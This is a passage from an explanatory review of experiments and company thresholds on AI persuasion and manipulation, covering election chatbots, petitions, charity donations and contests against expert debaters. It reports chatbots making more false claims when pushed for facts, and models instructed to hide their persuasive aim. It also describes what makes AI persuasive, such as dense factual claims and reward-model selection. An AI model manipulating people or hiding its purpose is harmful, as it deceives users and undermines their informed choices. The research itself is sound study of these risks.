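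The lack of a difference between the models is weak evidence that manipulation isn't improving. If the 421 people were split evenly between the two models, and about half of each group signed a petition, the difference in signing rates would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points. The study would probably have missed a real improvement of five points. Outsiders can't easily check the conclusion about the alert thresholds, because DeepMind's written account doesn't give the size of effect that would trigger an alert.

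In October 2026, Google DeepMind published a much longer assessment for its newest model, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, with a section on harmful manipulation. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the report's summary of the thresholds that the model might be approaching if it had no safeguards. They concern cyberattacks, biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. Manipulation isn't among them, which suggests that DeepMind still considers its models some way below the manipulation threshold. It can no longer be confident that they are below the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks.

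### Which definitions an experiment could settle

OpenAI's Low and Medium levels are the easiest to test. Researchers can randomly assign people to read a model's article or a newspaper op-ed, or to talk to a model or an ordinary person, and compare how much their ratings change. They would have to decide in advance how large a gap still counts as "comparable", which is a normal step in experiments. If op-eds move readers by six points and the model's articles by five, the model might reach Medium under one margin and miss it under another.

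No experiment could settle whether a model has reached OpenAI's High level, because nobody knows what a "country-wide change agent" would score. Researchers could compare a model with a famous politician's speeches, but removing the politician's name would leave out the effect of reputation, while keeping it would mean measuring trust in the politician as well as the words. Replacing "country-wide change agent" with "the best available human persuaders" would make the level testable, and AI has now passed that test in text conversations. But the change would also remove the connection with elections, which was OpenAI's reason for the level.

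An experiment could more easily rule out the Critical level than confirm it. Researchers could define "almost anyone" as 95% of participants and test whether a model can persuade them to give up part of their payment for no good reason. A model that failed to persuade most of them would not be Critical. Existing evidence suggests that current systems are below that level, since about half of the opponents in the 2026 contest didn't change their minds even on a political opinion, where doing so required no sacrifice. But success with a small payment wouldn't prove that the model could get people to empty their savings or betray their country, and no ethics committee would allow a test of that. King says DeepMind is still working out how to test manipulation ethically even on deeply held personal beliefs.

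DeepMind's threshold combines something an experiment can measure with something it can't. In simplified form, the expected harm is a product:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{people reached} \times \text{extra share who act} \times \text{average harm to each}$$

Suppose an experiment finds that a fraudster's chatbot raises the share of people who make a bad investment by five percentage points. If a million people talk to it, there are 50,000 extra victims, and if each loses $2,000, the losses total $100 million. If only 20,000 people talk to it, the total is $2 million. The experiment measures only the five-point effect. The number of users has to come from evidence about reach, and the loss per victim from a judgement about harm, so two researchers could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether a model had reached the threshold.

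Flashcards are a sensible stand-in for a world without generative AI, but that world also contains human fraudsters and canvassers who hold conversations. A model that persuades far better than flashcards might add little to what a skilled human can already do, apart from doing it far more cheaply and to many more people at once. An experiment with human persuaders as the control group would separate the effect of having a conversation from the effect of having it with an AI.

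Experiments alone could settle whether a model reaches DeepMind's alert thresholds if the company published the numbers before testing. They couldn't settle whether a model meets OpenAI's 2026 description of harmful manipulation, because it concerns what people do with a model and sets no level of ability to test for. OpenAI's monitoring could still provide evidence that experiments lack, such as how many influence campaigns use its models and how many people respond to them, but outsiders would depend on OpenAI to publish it.

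## 2024 and 2025: experiments on AI messages and conversations

Academic researchers were measuring the persuasiveness of existing AI models while AI companies were deciding what level should worry them. The early experiments mostly used static messages and gave sceptics good reasons for doubt. Experiments on conversations, most of them published in 2024 and 2025, found much larger effects.

### Static messages

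In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues compared real propaganda articles with ones written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Among 8,221 people, the two kinds of article shifted opinions by similar amounts. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025), Bai, Voelkel and colleagues tested messages about proposed policies, including polarising ones. They measured attitudes directly, because people can think well of a message without changing their minds. The models' messages were about as persuasive as messages written by ordinary people.

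Huang and Wang (2023) pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. According to a summary in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, they found that AI and human communicators were equally good at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing intentions. Since the analysis appeared in 2023, few of its experiments can have involved models as capable as GPT-4. Equality with humans is also not entirely reassuring, since OpenAI's old framework rated a model that matched typical human writing as a Medium risk because of how much it could write.

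Tailoring political messages to individuals added little to their persuasiveness in two studies. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 people's details during a survey so that it could write each of them a tailored political message. The messages were persuasive, but there was no statistically significant difference between tailored and generic ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, got a similar result on controversial American issues. They also found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

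There was some evidence on the other side. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four studies of political advertisements tailored to individuals. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) describes the advantage of tailoring in these studies as modest but reliable. The results may not conflict, because an experiment can easily miss a very small advantage.

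The most encouraging result for sceptics came from *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2024), in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 720 messages on about 26,000 people. Twenty-four models wrote the messages, which covered ten American political issues. Larger models were more persuasive, but each increase in size helped less than the one before, and the best models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and kept to the subject. The leading models already did this almost perfectly, so making them bigger could hardly help. If that had been true of persuasion in general, later models would have been little more dangerous than GPT-4.

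### Conspiracy theories, debates and quizzes

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended the conversation thinking the theory was more likely false than true.

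A later study by Rand, Pennycook and others tested whether people were simply deferring to a machine. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that the AI's arguments reduced belief even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The effect therefore seems to have come from the arguments themselves.

This is strong evidence that a short conversation can have a lasting effect, but it may not apply to elections. The model was arguing for the truth, and a fact-checker found nearly all of a sample of its claims accurate. Believers may also never have met anyone who could answer their specific arguments. Most voters, by contrast, have already heard the case against their candidate many times and will soon hear their own side's case again.

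In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human opponents. Participants debated an assigned topic online with either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received basic personal information about the participant, such as age and political leaning. Carrillo and colleagues cite the main result from 820 participants, which was that GPT-4 with this information had 81.7% higher odds of changing someone's opinion than a human opponent did. An 81.7% increase in odds means a smaller percentage increase in the number of people persuaded. For example, if human opponents persuaded 30 people in 100, GPT-4 would have persuaded about 44.

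Without the personal information, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance. Salvi's experiment was therefore the best evidence at the time that personalisation matters, and it is hard to reconcile with the weak results for tailored messages. Personal details may be more useful in a debate, where a model can choose which argument to make next. But the comparison between GPT-4 with and without the information was much less precise than the headline figure suggests.

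The human debaters in that experiment had little reason to try hard. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* by letting human persuaders earn bonuses. The 1,242 participants took an online quiz while a persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried by text to steer them towards a particular answer. Quiz-takers chose that answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human. Claude's lead was largest when the persuaders were promoting wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%).

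The quiz experiment shows that a model can mislead people better than motivated amateurs can, even when the people it misleads have an incentive to be right. But someone who doesn't know the answer to a quiz question has no existing belief to defend, whereas voters may have supported the same party for decades.

### Chatbots that argued for candidates

On 4 December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published papers by overlapping teams on political conversations with AI. The *Nature* paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), tested whether chatbots could influence people's choice between candidates of rival parties, which canvassers had found hardest to influence. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald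 Trump. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers told the chatbot to be respectful, use facts and tailor its case to the person. They ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates from 0 to 100 and said how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows how far apart the two groups were after talking to chatbots that supported opposing candidates. For Canada and Poland, it gives the results for chatbots that were allowed to use facts.

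| Election | Participants | Gap in preference, in points | Gap in the share naming each candidate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 2,118 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

These experiments on candidates compared two persuasive chatbots, so each gap combines two opposing effects. On average, each chatbot accounts for about half of the gap. In Poland, for example, people who talked to the chatbot supporting Karol Nawrocki moved 5.2 points towards him. A single chatbot's effect on votes was also smaller than it might appear from the table. In the United States, the share of participants who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a chat with the chatbot supporting her, and the share for Trump rose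 by 1.4 points after a chat with the one supporting him.

Press accounts tended to report the effect on the opposing candidate's supporters, who had more room to move. Their figures differ for how far the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris's supporters. In a Cornell University article, Waldron reports that it moved them 1.51 points in conversations about policy, and that the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump's supporters 3.9 points. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by about ten points, which Rand, a senior author of both papers, called "a shockingly large effect".

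The claim that chatbots were about four times as effective as advertisements is based on the 3.9-point figure, the most favourable American result, which covers only one chatbot's conversations about policy with opposing voters. Averaged over everyone, each American chatbot moved preferences by roughly 1.4 points, not much more than the point or so that Coppock and colleagues found for advertisements in 2016. The two studies measured opinions differently, so the comparison is rough. The chatbots' effects in Canada and Poland were clearly larger than anything found for American advertisements, but nobody ran the same experiment with Canadian or Polish advertisements.

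American voters probably moved less because they had firmer opinions. Lin and colleagues' statistical models, which rely heavily on people's first ratings, explained 94% of the variation in final ratings in the United States and about 79% in Canada and Poland. One of the journal's referees points out in *Peer Review File* (2025) that presidential nominees are among the best-known people in politics and that Trump in particular inspires strong opinions.

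An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs fits this explanation. Among 193 people without extreme views, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one arguing against it. Strong opponents became 14.8 points more supportive than a control group, though that comparison included only 99 people. Traditional campaigns also have more effect on ballot measures than on races between parties, so the chatbots had the most effect where political scientists would have expected it.

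Telling the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence cut the gap in preference from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. Removing personalisation in Poland made no significant difference. Lin and colleagues assigned these instructions at random, so this is better evidence than their analysis of which tactics the chatbots happened to use.

The chatbots also made some Harris and Trump supporters keener to vote. Among Harris supporters who had not been certain to vote, those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot rated their chance of voting 5.2 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Trump one. The equivalent difference among Trump supporters was 4.0 points. In Canada, the chatbots had no reliable effect on either side's supporters. Nobody checked whether the participants in either country voted.

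### What was left after a month

Lin and colleagues surveyed the American participants again more than a month later. They estimated the share of the effect that remained with this equation:

$$t_2 - t_0 = b_0 + b_1(t_1 - t_0) + b_2t_0$$

Here, *t*₀ is a person's rating before the chat, *t*₁ the rating straight afterwards and *t*₂ the rating at the later survey. The value of *b*₁ is 1 if people keep all of their change and 0 if none of it lasts. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published with the paper, roughly a third of the effect persisted.

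The method is better at detecting small effects. In simulated studies, it detected a remaining effect 85% of the time, compared with 41% for simply comparing the two groups at the later survey. But the simulations assumed that people's first two ratings contained no random error, and people don't place a slider in exactly the same spot each time. Someone's second rating may be closer than her first to what she really thinks, and her third will then tend to resemble the second even if the chatbot had no effect on her. This could inflate the equation's measure of persistence, so the estimate of one third may be too high.

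The British experiments in the *Science* paper, which used a control group, give the estimate some support, since around two-fifths of the effect remained after a month. But even if a third of the 2.9-point American gap lasted, that would be only about one point, and it would be the combined effect of two chatbots. A campaign that wanted a larger effect on election day would have to hold the conversation closer to the vote or repeat it, and nobody had yet shown that several political conversations have a larger effect than one.

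### What made the chatbots persuasive

In the *Science* paper, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues used 19 models and 707 political issues to find out what makes a conversation persuasive. The paper covers 42,357 people. The preprint's figure of 76,977 participants was the number of responses, and many people evidently took part more than once.

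The researchers randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Telling them to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were just told to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, which had reduced prejudice on doorsteps in Miami, did worse than the basic instruction. Perhaps asking questions left the model fewer turns for arguments, or perhaps people care less about being listened to by a program.

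Models told to use facts made more checkable claims, and so did most of the other more persuasive versions. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasive effect. The number of checkable claims per conversation explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions. Across strategies, the correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be negligible or almost perfect. These are only associations, because the researchers did not vary the number of claims alone. An instruction to use evidence may also make a model sound more serious or stay on the subject.

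Training also made a large difference. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open-source models, the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Training the models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations did not significantly help.

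The reward model raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Anyone can download the smaller Llama, so a company's rules about its own products wouldn't stop a propagandist from adding one. The reward model added only about 0.6 points for models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained heavily.

Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and less than one point with each of the three methods tested. The most elaborate method used people's age, politics, trust in AI and their own explanation of their views. A real advantage this small is very hard to detect without tens of thousands of conversations, which explains the earlier disagreement fairly well. The result also counts against the old fear that AI would win elections by exploiting people's personal data. Still, even a chatbot without stored data gets information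 about a person from every reply, so the experiments don't show that responding to the individual is useless.

Hackenburg and colleagues then used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive, given the AI model, its training and its instructions. These had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across the experiments. Among people who had initially disagreed, the effect was 26.5 points, compared with an average of 15.2. A determined user could therefore be much more persuasive than the averages suggest, at least for the length of a survey.

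### Persuasion at the expense of accuracy

The most persuasive chatbots also made more false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and rated 81% accurate. Telling the chatbots to use facts made their claims less accurate, sometimes much less. For GPT-4o as updated in March 2025, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with the other instructions. The chatbots averaged 22 claims in each of the 500 most persuasive conversations, compared with 5.6 overall. Nearly 30% of the claims in those 500 conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

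According to Waldron, Rand suspects that a chatbot pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing claims. False claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth", Rand said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. When the researchers told Llama to use invented information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the total number of claims was taken into account.

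The trade-off may therefore be avoidable. Training Llama on successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by nearly five percentage points without making it significantly more or less persuasive. A chatbot restricted to true claims might persuade almost as well, if it had enough of them. This supports the sceptics who think AI could improve political debate, but it also means that removing falsehoods would leave most of the persuasive power intact. As Rand says, true claims can mislead by leaving things out.

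The accuracy figures depend on an AI fact-checker. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professionals (a correlation of 0.84), but the professionals checked only 198 messages, all written by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so its reliability is less certain for the models that made the most errors.

Lin and colleagues also found that in all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, although all had instructions to be truthful. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the pattern, which makes bias in the AI fact-checker a less likely explanation.

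### Why conversations gave different results

A conversation gives a model more ways to persuade than a single message does. The model can respond to a person's doubts and make far more claims, and the person has to think about the subject in order to reply. In the British experiments, the messages were only 200 words long, while the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so the advantage of conversation may come partly from the greater amount of material. A fairer test would compare a conversation with an equally long article.

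The amount of information could also help explain why Argyle and colleagues saw no clear benefit from interaction, if their interactive messages contained little more information than the generic one. Or they may have missed a real benefit, since their studies were smaller than those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who found a benefit of about three points.

The finding about model size changed for a similar reason. A short message leaves little for a better model to improve once it is clear and relevant, but a longer conversation tests whether the model can recall evidence and deal with unexpected objections. Across all the models in the conversation experiments, persuasive effect rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used to train them:

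$$\text{gain in points} = 1.59 \times \log_{10}(\text{increase in computing power})$$

Ten times the computing power gives 1.59 more points, and a hundred times gives about 3.2. Returns are still diminishing, since each equal gain takes ten times as much computing power as the last. The relationship was clearest among open-source models given identical training, some of them very small by 2025 standards. Among models that companies had each trained in their own way, the gain was only 0.32 points for each tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85.

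The earlier conclusion that size alone would not make the leading models vastly more persuasive was correct. But sceptics could not safely infer that the models would stop becoming more persuasive, because companies also change how they train them. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. By the formula above, getting that improvement from size alone would take about 160 times the computing power.

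### Paid participants and susceptible people

The participants were paid to talk to a chatbot, whereas real voters can ignore one. Simon and Altay had raised the same objection to earlier experiments. One referee in *Peer Review File* adds that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to its arguments. Vargiu and Nai point out that real campaigns also expose voters to competing messages.

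This is a strong objection to any forecast of how many votes AI will change, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI can persuade the people who talk to it. Participants were randomly assigned, so payment can't explain the difference between the groups, and few dropped out after assignment (between 1.7% and 3.5% in the British experiments). Real users might be more persuadable than paid ones, since someone who asks a chatbot about an election out of curiosity may be undecided, or less persuadable, since someone who enjoys arguing about politics may not change their mind. Researchers later studied the cost of getting voters to talk to a chatbot.

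According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which makes its effect in real campaigns uncertain. Knowing this could have made them play along, but it could equally have put them on their guard. If it put them on their guard, a chatbot that hid its purpose might be more effective.

Another sceptical argument is that AI persuades only certain people. Carrillo and colleagues make this claim in the title of their paper on Talk2AI, a study in Italy in spring 2025. The 770 adult participants each had four weekly conversations with one of four models about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, they rated how convinced they were by their original arguments and how much their opinion had changed. They also divided an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

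People who were strongly convinced of their original arguments at the start mostly stayed convinced. Reported changes of opinion were larger among people who trusted AI more, and among those who were more agreeable, more outgoing or fonder of thinking hard. The researchers conclude that persuasion depends more on stable personal traits than on what happens in a conversation.

The results don't justify the word "only". Talk2AI had no control group, so it can't show how much anyone's opinion would have changed without the AI. It measured how much people thought they had changed, and many gave fairly high scores. It also encouraged resistance by offering participants ready-made replies, such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", early in each conversation. A link between trust and reported change shows that some people reported more change than others, but nearly everyone could still have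 changed a little.

The more modest claim that some people are easier to persuade has better support. In an exploratory analysis of the Canadian experiment, Lin and colleagues found larger effects among people who trusted AI more, and in Poland they found smaller effects among older people. If trust makes people easier to persuade, the susceptible group could grow as more people come to rely on AI, and the finding would then reassure sceptics less.

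Talk2AI offers better support for doubts about reach. Carrillo and colleagues invited 2,545 people from an online survey panel, and only 814 completed all four conversations.

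## 2026: AI against expert persuaders, and effects on what people do

By the end of 2025, researchers had shown that a conversation with an AI system could change people's political opinions, often by around ten points on a 100-point scale. But most experiments measured only what people said they thought, and the human persuaders in them were mostly amateurs. In 2026, two overlapping teams, largely from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), published two papers, one on what people do after talking to AI and one on how AI compares with expert human persuaders.

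### Petitions and donations

For the paper on behaviour, published in April, Hackenburg and colleagues ran two studies with 14,779 British adults. A computer assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions. In the treatment group, a model spent about seven minutes trying to get the person to sign, and was instructed not to reveal this aim. The table shows how much more the treatment group did than the control group.

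| Action | First study (September 2025) | Second study (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | 12.8 percentage points | 19.7 percentage points |
| Directing charity money to the group behind the petition rather than elsewhere | 11.3 percentage points | 6.1 percentage points |
| Giving part of their own bonus to that group | 8p | Not measured |
| Clicking a screen up to 100 times to raise money for it | 2.3 clicks | Not measured |

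The second study used some newer models, but also different instructions and some different petitions. Its higher figure for signing therefore doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in six months.

AI did best at getting people to do something quick and free. Participants had bonuses of between 50p and £4, so 8p was a small part of what they could have given. Even those with £2 or £4 gave only 12p more than the control group. The extra clicks came partly from a petition about child poverty, and without that petition the effect on clicking was not statistically significant.

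The chatbot versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and information seems to be part of the reason. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, how much people felt they had learned correlated closely with the effect on their support (0.87) but not with the effect on signing (−0.15). Telling a model to supply facts nearly tripled its effect on support compared with other instructions, but made almost no difference to signing.

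In the second study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies, all of which raised signing. Giving facts about the issue raised it least, by 16.2 percentage points. Leading people from small commitments to larger ones raised it by 20.6 points, and getting them to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2. Letting the model choose among all the techniques raised it most, by 23.7 points. These differences are fairly small, and the researchers suspect that getting people into the conversation matters more than what the model does in it.

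This paper supports concern about AI persuasion because it is evidence that the effects go beyond survey ratings. Most of the extra signatures came from existing sympathisers, and campaigns care a great deal about them because an election can depend on which side's supporters vote. Experiments that measure only attitudes would largely miss AI's effect on whether sympathisers act.

Sceptics can reply that AI mostly got people to act on opinions they already held, which is hard to call a harm, although the models did hide their purpose. The missing correlation also makes it hard to forecast votes from a ten-point change in attitudes. And because the studies had no human persuaders, they can't show how many signatures a volunteer would have collected in the same seven minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier petition experiments and found that AI's effects were comparable to, and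 in many cases larger than, those of other methods, including face-to-face canvassing. But the earlier experiments varied too much for a firm comparison.

### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

Two months later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI directly with humans in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, analysing 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. When they revised the paper in November, they gave it the title mentioned at the start of this account, which limits the claim to "text-based dialogue".

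Each persuader, either a person or one of several leading AI models, argued for one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age. The chats usually lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers told the models to focus on providing information, which had worked best in their 2025 experiments. They didn't tell participants whether the persuader was human, though replies of nearly 300 words arriving within a second would have strongly suggested an AI.

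The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to expert debaters and canvassers. Some were random members of Prolific, an online survey panel. The researchers found the most persuasive ordinary people by holding a four-round tournament with 1,154 competitors before the contest with AI, and invited roughly the best tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also voted on which policies to use, picking those they expected to argue for most persuasively. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

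Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which depended on how well they did relative to AI. The results in the June version were as follows:

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect on attitudes, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
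| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, issues sent a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, 8 more hours of paid preparation | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters used a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in an old conversation. They could also see how much each of their own conversations had changed the other person's view. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims.

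But they didn't become clearly more persuasive. The best estimate of their improvement was one point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Measured against AI's results in the same study, they had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and trailed by 4.1 afterwards. (The 4.6 in the table compares them with AI's average over three studies.)

The canvassers did slightly worse than the tournament winners, despite their experience. They were used to persuading people in person, and when typing they couldn't use their voice or facial expressions, or see how someone was reacting. Their result is good evidence that AI beats them at typed conversation, but weak evidence about how they would compare on a doorstep.

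An average could hide a few people who are more persuasive than AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two studies, and the highest was 9.9 points, four points below AI. Their method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average, because someone with about 20 conversations can do well by luck. Without that adjustment, three of 318 estimates were significantly above AI's. If the humans had really been as good as AI, chance would have produced about 16. This makes it unlikely that the sample contained many people who could match AI. It is weaker evidence about the most gifted politicians or preachers, who weren't in the sample.

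AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially opposed the policy and, to a lesser extent, among people who knew less about the subject. In the first two studies, participants were somewhat more likely to drop out of conversations with humans, which could have distorted the comparison. But AI's lead remained above zero when the researchers recalculated it under the least favourable assumptions about the people who dropped out.

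### Length, speed and the number of claims

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and started almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To find out whether these differences in length and speed explained the result, the researchers tested a version of the AI that had to wait about 92 seconds and write about 51 words per reply.

The delay was easy to impose, but models follow instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore changed the requested length each day, using this formula:

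$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here ℓ is the length requested on day *t*, *E* is the debaters' average, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of planned conversations already completed. If the debaters averaged 50 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations, the formula would give a new target of about 43 words. By the end, the model's average would be close to 50.

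Under these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Participants rated the limited AI about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they learned from it. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell about half as much, and participants found the limited AI more human.

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI won because it could fit more information into a conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Claim density, the number of such claims, explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups of humans and versions of AI. After accounting for it, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and humans.

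Claim density predicted the effect whether or not the claims were true. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is about one every 23 seconds, so hardly anyone could check them during the chat. People may take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

The evidence for this mechanism is stronger than in 2025, because the researchers limited the AI's output instead of only observing which conversations worked. But they changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Longer replies also have room for more examples and answers to objections, as well as more claims.

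The figures for the coached debaters also don't fit the theory perfectly. An increase of 54%, or about 1.6 claims, implies they went from roughly three claims per conversation to between four and five. The limited AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters were therefore more persuasive per claim, perhaps because they chose better claims or did something else that the count doesn't capture.

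### Whether this is superhuman persuasion

Hackenburg previewed these results in a talk, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?* (2026), subtitled "The Science of Superhuman Persuasion". If "superhuman" means more persuasive than the best humans the researchers could recruit, in typed conversations about policy, then AI has reached that level. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is satisfied with that standard. In *Import AI 462* (2026), he calls the results "definitive" and describes the limits on length and speed as "artificial constraints".

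Clark has a point, since writing quickly is part of what the system can do, and nobody who uses AI to persuade people by text would make it wait a minute and a half before answering. But he had applied a lower standard a year earlier, when he announced in *Import AI 414* that "Superpersuasion is here" (Clark, 2025) after the quiz experiment in which Claude beat members of the public who were working for bonuses.

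An advantage in volume is less alarming than what many people imagine when they hear "superhuman persuasion". It doesn't require special insight into human minds, and nothing in these experiments resembles OpenAI's old Critical level, the power to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026), who writes for the research organisation Forethought, reserves "genuinely superhuman" for systems that are meaningfully better, in several important ways, than the most gifted humans at their own specialities. One example is Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion. Linch also counts building relationships, capturing attention and inventing ideologies as persuasion, and by that broad standard puts current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional.

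The advantage may also depend on the medium. A 294-word reply would take about two minutes to say aloud at an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, and few people would listen to several in a row. A phone call would therefore impose limits a little like those in the experiment, and AI might lose much of its lead.

Even under those limits, AI tied with elite debaters who had spent about 16 paid hours preparing. An older model had already come close to this standard in formal debates. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 debates between Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters, in which the model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 competitors. Independent raters judged who had argued better, which is different from changing anyone's mind. But for a campaign, a system that argues as well as an elite debater and can hold thousands of conversations at once might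 be nearly as useful as a better one. Whether AI is superhuman therefore matters less for elections than how many people will talk to it.

### The charity contest

In the April paper, information had been the least effective way to get signatures, which gave some reason to expect that humans would do better than AI when the aim was to get people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with Save the Children, a cause the canvassers knew well. Between 2016 and 2023, the team at the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each.

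Eighteen canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model that had done best in the earlier studies. The researchers told the model to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves, rather than about the problem in general. After the chat, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

In the June version of the paper, AI raised donations by 17.2p compared with the control group and the canvassers raised them by 6.4p, a difference of 10.8p (interval 6.4p to 15.1p). In the November version, the difference was 14.7p. The June abstract describes AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, but this ratio is much less certain than the difference, because the interval for the canvassers' effect ran from zero to 12.8p. AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

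Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven psychological techniques the researchers asked about, although the AI's instructions mentioned only one. The largest difference was in helping people plan how they would act. These ratings are weak evidence of why the AI did better, because someone who has just agreed to give money may think well of everything the persuader did.

Linch accepts that AI beat the experts in the laboratory but thinks the paper substantially overstates the charity result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real donations. This objection is fair, since the participants had only just received the money, couldn't give more than £1 of it, and didn't have to find a bank card. Five years ago, Simon would have doubted that chatbots could outdo experienced fundraisers, but now accepts that they can, "at least in an experimental setting".

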